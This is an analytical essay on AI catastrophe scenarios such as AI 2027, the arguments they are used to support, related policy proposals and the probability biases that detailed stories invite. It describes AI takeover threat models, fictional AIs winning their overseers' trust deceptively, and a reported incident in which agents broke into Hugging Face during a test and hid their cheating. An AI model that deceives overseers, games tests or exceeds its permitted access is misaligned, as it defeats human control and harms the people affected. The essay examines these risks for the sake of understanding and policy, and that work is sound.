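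titotal and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about how far clever thinking can replace experiments, and neither could settle it. titotal had evidence, but mostly about human researchers, and the estimate of 60 years explicitly leaves out an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo addressed the case that matters for the scenarios, but he admitted making up his 50% and suspected that titotal's numbers were no better. The investigation shows that "AGI Ruin" was wrong to present this weapon as a safe minimum, because a lower bound should be something we can be confident is achievable, and nobody had managed the first step towards the weapon.

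Other critics thought that the chemistry would require something like the machinery of living cells. According to *grey goo is unlikely*, a machine that controlled atoms in this way would need "something very much like an enzyme", which living cells already use. Gwern had partly taken this view in 2022, ruling out a tiny machine that could take apart any molecule and choosing a swarm loosely inspired by living cells. titotal made a similar point about bacteria, which are more fragile than the imagined nanofactories but "have the distinct advantage of actually existing".

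In November 2023, Yudkowsky commented under titotal's post that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" when describing the bacteria. He said that "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build the material. He was still describing much the same machine.

The reasons the 2025 stories used biological weapons are less clear. Criticism of nanotechnology probably contributed. The dates may also have mattered, because a story that ends in 2027 or 2030 needs a weapon closer to existing science than a story set in an unspecified future. Readers had just lived through a pandemic, and AI companies were already testing their systems for biological risks. Kokotajlo, at least, had not ruled out nanotechnology, since he gave it even odds in 2023. The choice may partly reflect what readers would accept, as the *AI 2027* team's cautious treatment of persuasion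 did.

The agreement between these stories is weak evidence that biology is the most likely weapon, because the writers were not working independently. Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote two of the six in the table. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story. He uses "chemical mist sprayed into an anthill" only as a simile for U3's weapon. Two months later, *AI 2027* ended with an actual chemical spray, though this may be a coincidence.

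### Catastrophes without a weapon

Some researchers think an attack is the wrong thing to imagine. In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described two other ways to lose control, rejecting the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving goals we can measure and much less good at achieving what we want. An AI told to reduce reported crime, for instance, might discourage people from reporting it. As such systems run more companies and government departments, society increasingly serves the measured goals, and people gradually lose the ability to correct this. The scenario does not have to kill anyone. Christiano suggests that humanity might still spread to the stars, with human values as only one influence among many on what happens there.

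Christiano's second version is more violent. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that is useful to them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes some of them fail, those failures disrupt other automated systems, and people can't regain control. He doesn't name a weapon, and the scenario doesn't require the AIs to have a master plan.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill those roles better, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want. One loss can also lead to another. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore its voters, who then find it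 harder to defend their incomes. In the worst case, people could no longer get what they need to live, even though nobody had attacked them.

These stories don't need a hidden trigger, because everyone might see what was happening and still not stop it. A company or country that held back would lose to one that didn't. But the stories do need a reason why people who start with the votes, the armies and the off switches would put up with this for years. They also lead less clearly to mass death. Someone could accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about lost influence and still expect people to live comfortably, much as pets do.

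The line between the two kinds of story isn't sharp. Bostrom suggested that an AI confident that nobody could stop it might not bother to attack us, and that we could die because its construction projects destroyed our habitat. The race ending of *AI 2027* also looks much like gradual disempowerment between the loss of control and the killing, except that the AIs are plotting. The spread of factories in the story could have put people in serious danger even if Consensus-1 had never used its weapons.

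### When people are the attackers

Only some misuse scenarios involve a superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes takeover by the people who control a superintelligence from the risks of new destructive technologies, such as biological weapons. An attack with such a weapon could require much less from AI than a takeover would. In the simplest scenario, a terrorist group wants to kill a great many people but lacks the skill, and a chatbot provides some of it.

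This AI only has to explain something the group doesn't know. It doesn't need goals of its own, influence over a government or any robots. The scenario therefore leaves out most of the steps that come before the spray in *AI 2027*, and it can be set in the present. Other questions matter more, such as whether groups like this exist and whether they fail for lack of knowledge or for lack of materials, money and practice.

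It is also harder to make a story about terrorists end with most people dead. Terrorists can't expect to infect nearly everyone unnoticed or send drones after the survivors, and the rest of the world can still respond with its hospitals, police and AI systems. Matching the death toll in *AI 2027* would take a far more destructive weapon or a great many attackers. But terrorists who are willing to die don't need to keep the power stations running afterwards.

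*AI 2027* and Clymer's story both include a misuse threat early on, but terrorists don't use the AI in an attack in either story. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-1 could give terrorists "substantial help" with biological weapons in late 2025, and the company reassures the government that the model will refuse. In Clymer's story, the company OpenEye holds back an early system called U2.5 until it has safeguards. Clymer compares releasing it without them to putting Ted Kaczynski, the American who killed people with mail bombs, through a PhD in chemical weapons.

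That may be partly for the sake of the plot. A successful attack in 2026 could frighten governments into restricting AI well before it could take over, and both authors would then have to change the second half of their stories. The same could happen in reality, and an early disaster caused by misuse would then make a later loss of control less likely. But a frightened government might instead hurry to build more powerful AI for its own defence.

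Misuse and loss of control also call for different precautions. Training an AI to reliably refuse dangerous requests would be a good defence against terrorists who depend on its help, but it would do little about U3. Nobody asked U3 to build a weapon, and it had spent months giving OpenEye's engineers whatever answers would make them trust it.

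## What are the scenarios used to argue?

Writers use the same kind of scenario to argue that AI could kill most people, that it probably will, that little time is left to prevent it, that governments should adopt a particular policy, or that companies should test their models for a particular ability before release. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest, so it helps to write out the premises of each.

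### Could it happen?

Eli Lifland told the podcast AXRP that his team wrote *AI 2027* partly because, in his view, many people said there would be some sort of AI takeover but weren't "gaming out what that would actually look like".

1. Each step in the story could happen, given the steps before it.
2. The story ends with the death of most people.
3. Therefore, AI could kill most people.

The argument is valid, and one route is enough, but a coherent story alone doesn't establish the first premise. A novel about a perpetual-motion machine can be coherent even though the machine couldn't work. Each step of a scenario also has to fit what we know about physics, biology and governments. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the robot economy has some support of this kind and the weapon has none, so the story establishes the conclusion only for readers who already think such a weapon is possible.

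Authors who use a scenario to argue only that something could happen don't always make that clear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* does so by calling its scenario plausible and adding, "This isn't a likely scenario." The scenario is a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop, which almost every AI leader Axios asks in private reportedly names as their greatest fear.

### Is it likely?

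To get from possible to likely, the story has to stand for many others.

1. A misaligned AI will probably gain control of the world's governments and industry.
2. From there, most of the ways events could go end in mass death.
3. The story describes one of them.
4. Therefore, mass death is fairly likely.

The story appears only in the third premise, and the argument would be just as strong without it. Listing more weapons adds little, because every version of the story depends on an AI gaining control first. If the chance of that is 10%, the chance of mass death by any of these routes is at most 10%, however many weapons the author lists.

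A story can still reasonably change someone's estimate. A reader who gave AI takeover almost no chance because she couldn't see how software would ever get hold of factories may find the special economic zones in *AI 2027* a believable answer. She should then raise her estimate, though the story doesn't tell her by how much. (Added detail can also make a story feel likelier when it is actually less likely, which is a separate problem.)

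Some people who warn about extinction make a weaker claim about it than about loss of control. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, told the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI". He said only that extinction "could" follow. Lifland is much surer that people would lose control than that the AI would then kill everyone.

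### The chess master

When critics dispute the weapon in a scenario, defenders often reply that the details don't matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this argument in a 2008 essay, "Belief in Intelligence", with a weak chess player who can't say what move Garry Kasparov will make next but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. The chess comparison in *AI 2027* relies on the same argument.

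1. If one side in a contest is far more skilled, and skill decides the outcome, that side will win whatever moves it chooses.
2. A superintelligence would be far more skilled than people.
3. Skill would decide a conflict between them.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence that came into conflict with people would win.

The comparison with a better player is a good answer to the claim that AI can't be dangerous unless we can explain exactly how it would kill us. We can't predict all of a better player's moves, because if we could, we would be able to play just as well.

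The third premise is the weak point. Skill decides almost everything in chess because both players start with the same pieces, both can see the whole board, and there are no dice. Without those conditions, the prediction can fail. A grandmaster who starts with only a king can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Even when those conditions hold, a genius can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

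In the real world, people start out in control of the armies, the power stations and the off switches. An AI also couldn't learn everything it needed just by thinking, because somebody has to run the experiments, which was titotal's objection to nanotechnology scenarios.

However, people's starting advantage doesn't guarantee that they would win, just as a beginner at chess can start with an extra queen and still lose to a strong player. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome, because none has existed.

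Most of the race ending is about how the AI gets its pieces. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and then the government, and Consensus-1 gets a robot economy. By 2030 it has nearly everything on the board, and it is hard to see how people could win from there. The chess analogy therefore excuses the authors from knowing the last move. It doesn't excuse them from explaining why people gave away their pieces, and readers who doubt the story should concentrate on that part. (Nor does checkmate tell us what the winner does with the loser.)

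### How much time is left?

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. The argument that time is short starts from a claim like this.

1. Companies will probably automate AI research within a few years.
2. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards.
3. Learning how to make a superintelligence safe will take longer than that.
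4. Therefore, there won't be enough time unless people slow AI down.

The third premise matters because ten years is plenty of time to solve a problem that takes two years, but it is easy to forget when arguing about the first two premises. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a few months would probably not be enough, and he thought even a decade probably wouldn't be with only human researchers. He was more hopeful about a decade with help from trustworthy AIs, if we could get them.

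A dated story can show that its timetable is internally consistent, for example that a company would have enough chips to run its AI researchers, but not that the timetable is right. Lifland, who co-wrote one such story with Kokotajlo, told AXRP that his median for superintelligence was probably 2036. Superintelligence is a later milestone than automated research, so he and Kokotajlo may not disagree by much. Still, a government with ten years to prepare could try things that it couldn't in two.

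Even if Consensus-1 had waited until 2050 to use its weapons, people would have had only until about the end of 2027 to stop it.

### Would the policy break a link?

1. Without the policy, events will probably follow the story, or something like it, to catastrophe.
2. The policy would break a link in that chain.
3. Events would not reach the same end by another route.
4. The policy would do less harm than it prevents.
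5. Therefore, governments should adopt the policy.

Scenarios are most useful for the second premise, because they lay out the links in order. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps Agent-4 running partly because a Chinese company is only two months behind. A deal with China that both sides could verify would remove that reason. A large stockpile of vaccines wouldn't change anything until mid-2030, and by then Consensus-1 could choose another weapon.

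*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping the scenario at an early step, before anyone trains a dangerous AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, and would check compliance by tracking chips. The limit works as long as training a dangerous AI takes a great many chips, but it weakens over time as chips and algorithms improve. The proposal also includes restrictions on dangerous research, which could slow these improvements.

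Critics can also deny the first premise. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* finds its politicians too reckless to be believable. The story's committee is jubilant about its chance to beat China, while the reviewer thinks real governments would fear upsetting the nuclear balance. The review calls the scenario "not so scary" because the bad outcome requires irresponsible leaders. That isn't very reassuring, since irresponsible leaders exist, but the objection is still relevant because the case for a policy depends partly on what leaders would do without it.

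A policy can also be tailored too closely to one scenario. The Centre for Future Generations offers ten endings, which vary in how fast AI improves and how many developers share the lead. A deal between two governments looks much better if there are two leading companies than if there are twenty.

The fourth premise needs at least a rough probability. At the New York hearing, Council Speaker Julie Menin asked AI companies to quantify the worst case. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know the chance of catastrophe and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* quotes her as adding that companies shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them. She is right that the exact number hardly matters for precautions that require little sacrifice.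 But it matters for a ten-year halt to AI research, which would also delay new medicines. Someone might accept that delay to avoid a 20% risk but not a one-in-a-million risk.

### A story about what should happen

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published a different kind of scenario, *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* introduces "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

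Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of *Plan A*, explains its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The scenario stipulates that America makes only good decisions. Everyone else has to behave believably, and other countries try to thwart America when they have a reason to. Before the scenario came out, Lifland agreed with a similar description, in which *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending forecast what governments would do and was optimistic about making AI safe, while the new scenario would be optimistic about governments and forecast technical progress.

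Under the deal, both countries send inspectors to each other's datacentres and chip factories. The authors estimate the countries could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. They calculate that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to get a dangerous lead. This is one reason the plan aims to finish by about 2040. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use them for safety work inside datacentres the AIs can't leave.

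It would be a serious criticism of Plan A if inspectors could find only 80% of the chips or if China had no reason to agree, but not if America simply never signed such a deal. Lifland told AXRP that writing a scenario forces the team to work out what "all the rules actually need to be". A scenario has to include details such as who visits which building, while a treaty proposal can include just a general commitment to verify compliance.

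The drawback is that the story assumes the plan is adopted, which may be the hardest step. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a roughly 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse. Timewell lists the alternatives the authors sketch: sabotaging China's AI projects, spending some of America's lead on safety, racing at full speed, and stopping indefinitely. The plan's low odds of success are not enough to refute it, because a recommendation has to be judged against options like these.

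### Testing before release

Misuse scenarios support a narrower policy.

1. Some people want to kill a great many others and fail because they lack knowledge.
2. An AI model could supply that knowledge.
3. Tests can detect this before the model's release.
4. The developer will then withhold the model or add safeguards that work.
5. Therefore, testing before release would prevent some attacks.

AI developers have built this reasoning into their own rules. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Like a misuse scenario, each threshold specifies an attacker, what the attacker lacks, and what the model would add, but it gives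 no date and can be met without any deaths.

A company can justify these thresholds without believing that mass death is likely. It only has to think that an attack is plausible and that testing costs little compared with the harm an attack could do. Axios reports that 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as anything that killed over a million people or did $100 billion of damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, so the figure is little help in judging how likely the ending of *AI 2027* is.

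The fourth premise is the weakest. If a developer lets anyone download a model, users can remove its safeguards and run it privately, as Axios also points out. A test can reveal the danger, but the developer can't take the model back after release.

### Take out the weapon

A reader can find out what a story is used to argue by removing the weapon and checking which conclusions still follow. In *AI 2027*, for example, a reader could replace the sentence about the spray with "Consensus-1 then does whatever it wants with people".

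| Conclusion | Without the weapon |
|---|---|
| People could lose control of AI | Unchanged, because this happens in 2027 |
| AI could kill most people | Weaker, because the story no longer offers a route |
| AI will probably kill most people | Depends on whether an AI in control would want to, as it did before |
| There is little time left | Unchanged |
| The United States and China should slow AI down together | Unchanged for anyone who thinks losing control is bad enough |
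| Developers should test whether models help people make biological weapons | Gets no support from the ending, but still has support from misuse scenarios |

The story's political conclusions depend much less on the weapon than the weapon's fame suggests. Removing the committee's vote would weaken them far more than removing the weapon would, because the reader would no longer know why anyone let Agent-4 continue.

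### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

Kokotajlo came close to running this test himself on 30 September 2026, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his five-minute statement, he didn't name a weapon or describe how AI might kill anyone.

Kokotajlo started from a real event in July, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that about 700 agents took part and that agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. Kokotajlo said that companies that automated AI research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. People, like a company's board of directors, would rely on the AIs to explain what was going on. AIs can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so their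 good behaviour in tests will soon be almost worthless as evidence.

This is the middle of *AI 2027* without the ending, and the incident is better evidence for it than a story could be. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, testified at the same hearing. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, published the same day, he wrote that worries about AIs deceiving people had once been "confined to thought experiments". But agents that cheat on a test and hide it are evidence for only the early steps of the argument. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could run an economy or would want people dead.

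Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency. He complained that the testing organisation METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent just six days at OpenAI. He also wanted companies to use far less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half.

Cutting research would directly slow the intelligence explosion. Transparency would interrupt the chain of events only if somebody acted on what they learned, and in his own scenario the committee continues despite the leak about Agent-4.

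Several senators worried about China. Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." In terms of the argument above, she was saying that events would continue by another route despite the break. Ruben Gallego doubted this, because a government that censors the internet so heavily seemed unlikely to let AI agents operate uncontrolled. Rodriguez and Cox report another answer from Kokotajlo, that Chinese companies mostly build on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

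Scenarios had reached Congress earlier in a milder form. Mitre opened his March 2025 Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), by asking what the government would do if a company announced an AI equivalent to a million top programmers. The scenario doesn't describe what happens next, but it was enough to raise the question of whether America had a plan.

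### Whose interests do the stories serve?

Some critics suspect that these scenarios serve AI companies, by making their products sound powerful and by encouraging rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Others suspect that the writers started with a policy or a prediction of doom and wrote a story to fit it. Inference Magazine's review says that *AI 2027* reads "more like a backwards rationalisation" of how superintelligence could arrive. It also quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that *AI 2027* makes a terrible outcome look unavoidable and hides the points where people could intervene. She thinks this makes the outcome more likely.

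Kokotajlo addressed the first suspicion in his testimony. If companies really slow down, he said, the trend in automating AI research will "bend downwards", and everyone will be able to tell that it isn't "regulatory capture or safetywashing". That is a reasonable test of whether the companies mean what they say. The test doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a rule could slow the leading companies and still keep new ones from catching up. But his request would take away most of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for research, and it is hard to see why they would pay someone to ask for that.

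Plan A partly answers Saffron Huang, since it consists almost entirely of points where people could intervene. It lends more support to the other suspicion. Alexander says the authors moved their ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried about putting off "fancy Washington policymakers". They weren't hiding the ideas, which they published in a supplement, but they were clearly thinking about what would persuade readers.

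Neither motive shows that a premise is false. A reader who distrusts the authors can still check whether inspectors could find the chips, but should be more careful about steps supported only by the authors' judgement, such as the committee's vote.

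## Does added detail make a scenario seem likelier than it is?

A scenario can't be likelier than a less detailed claim that it implies. For any events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because A happens in every future where both happen. So "an AI kills most people in 2030 with a chemical spray" can't be likelier than "an AI kills most people in 2030". People often judge the more detailed claim likelier, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

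In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

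When another group rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating, which suggests the students weren't just taking "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version without the word "probable", in case students had an unusual idea of what it means. Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of these students, 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one. The extra green made the longer sequence look more like what the die would produce.

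Statistical training helped. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake about Linda in the rating version. Doctors' medical knowledge did not help them much. In 91% of cases, they ranked a rare symptom together with a common one as likelier than the rare symptom alone.

The experiment closest to AI scenarios took place in July 1982 at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The averages were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break, more than three times as high. (These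 are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less.)

No forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. The result also doesn't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who read only about the break may have forgotten about Poland and guessed too low. Likewise, a reader who raises her estimate of mass death after reading *AI 2027* is mistaken only if she thinks the story is likelier than mass death by any route. She may never notice the mistake, because nothing in the story prompts her to compare the two.

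Some details mislead more than others. In another of the experiments, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, the figure fell to 29%. A man's age helps explain his own heart attack but not another man's. A motive can have the same effect. Students thought a suspect was more likely to have killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than to have killed an employee at all.

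This is a problem for scenario writers, because a good scenario consists mostly of explanations. Consensus-1 has a reason to kill people, since it needs the space, and it can do without them because it has robots. These explanations make the ending more coherent, but each adds something else that has to be true.

However, Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary life. The questions were also only a sentence or two long. Their results are a good reason to be suspicious of a persuasive story, but we can't use them to calculate how far *AI 2027* has misled its readers.

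### Imagining it and listing the ways

Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 American presidential election, in which some students imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no further difference.

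The effect was less consistent in a second experiment, about college football. Students who imagined a good season for the previous champions were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record. The students knew they had been told to imagine the good season, and it still affected one of their predictions, which suggests that calling a story fiction may not be enough to cancel its effect.

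Listing the ways an event could happen also makes it seem likelier. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the formula:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(A, B) is the probability people assign to A rather than B when exactly one of them is true, and s is how strongly the evidence seems to support each description. Splitting a description into cases usually increases its support, because doing so reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes the cases more prominent.

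Suppose, for example, that "AI kills most people" has a support of 2 in someone's mind and "it doesn't" has 8. The judged probability is 2/10, or 20%. Now replace the first description with "AI kills most people with a plague, in a war, or by building over their farmland". If this raises its support to 4, the probability becomes 4/12, or 33%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Listing ways to avoid the disaster has the opposite effect. If that raised the support for survival from 8 to 16 and left the other side at 2, the probability would fall to 11%. (All these numbers are invented.)

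Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 52 expert physicians. They described a patient who had just had a heart attack and asked each physician how likely one of four outcomes was. On average, the physicians gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live for between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live longer. Exactly one of these has to happen, but the answers add up to 164%. When medical students considered only whether he would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the answers added up to 99%. This suggests that people neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than just exaggerating the chance of whatever they are asked about. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*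 that answers about two possibilities can also sum to more or less than 100%.

More evidence for each possibility can make the problem worse. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. These probabilities added up to a higher total when the text gave stronger evidence against every suspect. A set of AI scenarios might have the same effect if each gave readers good reasons to expect its ending.

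Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' political forecasts for about two decades, found a similar effect in actual scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to work through possible futures for Canada and Japan. As they considered more detailed versions, they gave higher probabilities, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible to this effect than those who stuck to one big idea, probably because they could more easily imagine how each story might come true.

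Authors should worry about this at least as much as readers, because people who write scenarios and run tabletop exercises for a living have imagined AI takeover in far more detail than their readers have. They know more about the subject as a result, but the imagining may also have raised their estimates of how likely a takeover is, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How likely is one particular ending?

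The conjunction fallacy concerns events joined by "and", such as the required steps in a story, and adding a step can't make the story more likely. Support theory mainly concerns alternatives joined by "or", such as different routes to the same outcome, and adding a route can't make that outcome less likely. People who hear "AI could kill everyone with a plague" often don't notice whether the plague has been added as a required step or as another route.

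In an invented example, the chance of AI takeover is 0.2, the chance that the AI then kills most people is 0.5, and the chance that it does so with one particular weapon is 0.05.

| Claim | Probability | Out of 1,000 futures |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 0.2 | 200 |
| AI takes over and kills most people | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 100 |
| AI takes over and kills most people with this weapon | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 5 |

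The story is one-twentieth as likely as the kind of outcome it illustrates. Proving that the weapon can't work would rule out the story but remove at most five of the hundred futures in which most people die. It might remove none, because an AI without that weapon might use another. A policy that halved the chance of takeover would remove fifty.

So a sceptic can be right that the story has only a 1 in 200 chance and still be wrong to ignore the danger. A believer can be right about the 10% and still be wrong to spend much time preparing for this weapon. (The 10% also leaves out attacks by people, which don't require an AI takeover.)

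### Can splitting a danger into steps make it look too small?

If a scenario has ten steps and each has a probability of 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. This result is correct if 0.8 is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, but it can be much too low if someone estimates each step without taking the earlier ones into account.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and we don't know whether superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. There is an 80% chance that it is, in which case each step succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise, each step succeeds 20% of the time. Each step on its own then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Multiplying ten 0.8s gives about 0.11, but the probability of all ten steps is 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.48. The first figure is too low because it counts our doubt about superintelligence's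 power ten times.

Other routes can lead to the same outcome. If two independent routes each have an 11% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20%. But AI scenarios are rarely independent, since most require an AI that is both very capable and misaligned.

Yudkowsky named this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy" in an essay on the website Arbital. He criticized people who split a claim into many stages, give each a modest probability, and multiply until the claim looks absurd. They often fail to consider how likely a later stage would seem if the earlier ones had come true. They are reluctant to assign a probability as high as 98%, even to stages that are nearly certain. They also treat a stage as necessary when the claim could come true without it.

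One of his examples is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the reasoning was weak, because surviving the first three stages would be evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should then have been above 50%.

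Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, made a similar calculation about *AI 2027*. According to *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, he gave each of eight conditions in the story a 5% chance and got 0.0000000039% for the whole scenario. The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5%. With 50% for each condition, the answer would be 0.4%, and with 80% it would be 17%. Some of the conditions should also become much likelier once others are true. A tiny probability for the exact story is reasonable, as Kokotajlo has said, but it doesn't mean that something like the story is almost impossible.

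It would be just as bad to invoke the "multiple-stage fallacy" whenever multiplying probabilities gives a small number. A scenario that really does need ten uncertain things to happen is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman summarise earlier research in which people generally overestimated the probability that several things would all happen.

The result also depends on which outcome is split into steps. In "AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)" (2022), Nate Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival requires five things, each with a probability of 0.8, our chance of surviving is only about 33%. Someone who splits the AI's plan into steps instead can use the same method to argue that the AI will probably fail. Neither calculation is very informative until its author shows that the steps are necessary and that each probability is conditional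 on the earlier steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to carefully estimate a scenario's probability one premise at a time. In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. The probability he gave each premise assumes that the earlier premises are true.

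| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
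| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His result was about 5%. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had gone up to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's argument avoids some of the problems with Marcus's calculation. Its six premises are broad enough to cover thousands of different stories, and none specifies a company, a weapon or a date before 2070. An *AI 2027*-style takeover would satisfy all six whether or not Consensus-1 used its spray. So Carlsmith's 5%, like p(doom), isn't an estimate of the probability of mass death.

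But the total is very sensitive to the premises that nobody knows how to measure. If we raised both of the 40% figures to 60%, the total would more than double, to about 12%, and it would be hard to say what evidence ruled that out. The revision shows how uncertain the original number was. Splitting the question up is still useful, because it lets readers who disagree with Carlsmith find out where, which a single guess of 5% wouldn't. For example, someone who thinks that building safe systems will be easy can lower the third number and leave the rest alone.

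### What can scenario writers do about it?

One remedy is to write several futures instead of one. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five main stories with two endings each. In "Plateau", progress slows because AI developers run out of good data. In one ending, people adapt to useful but limited AI, and the feared AI-made bioweapon never appears. In the other, a company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows.

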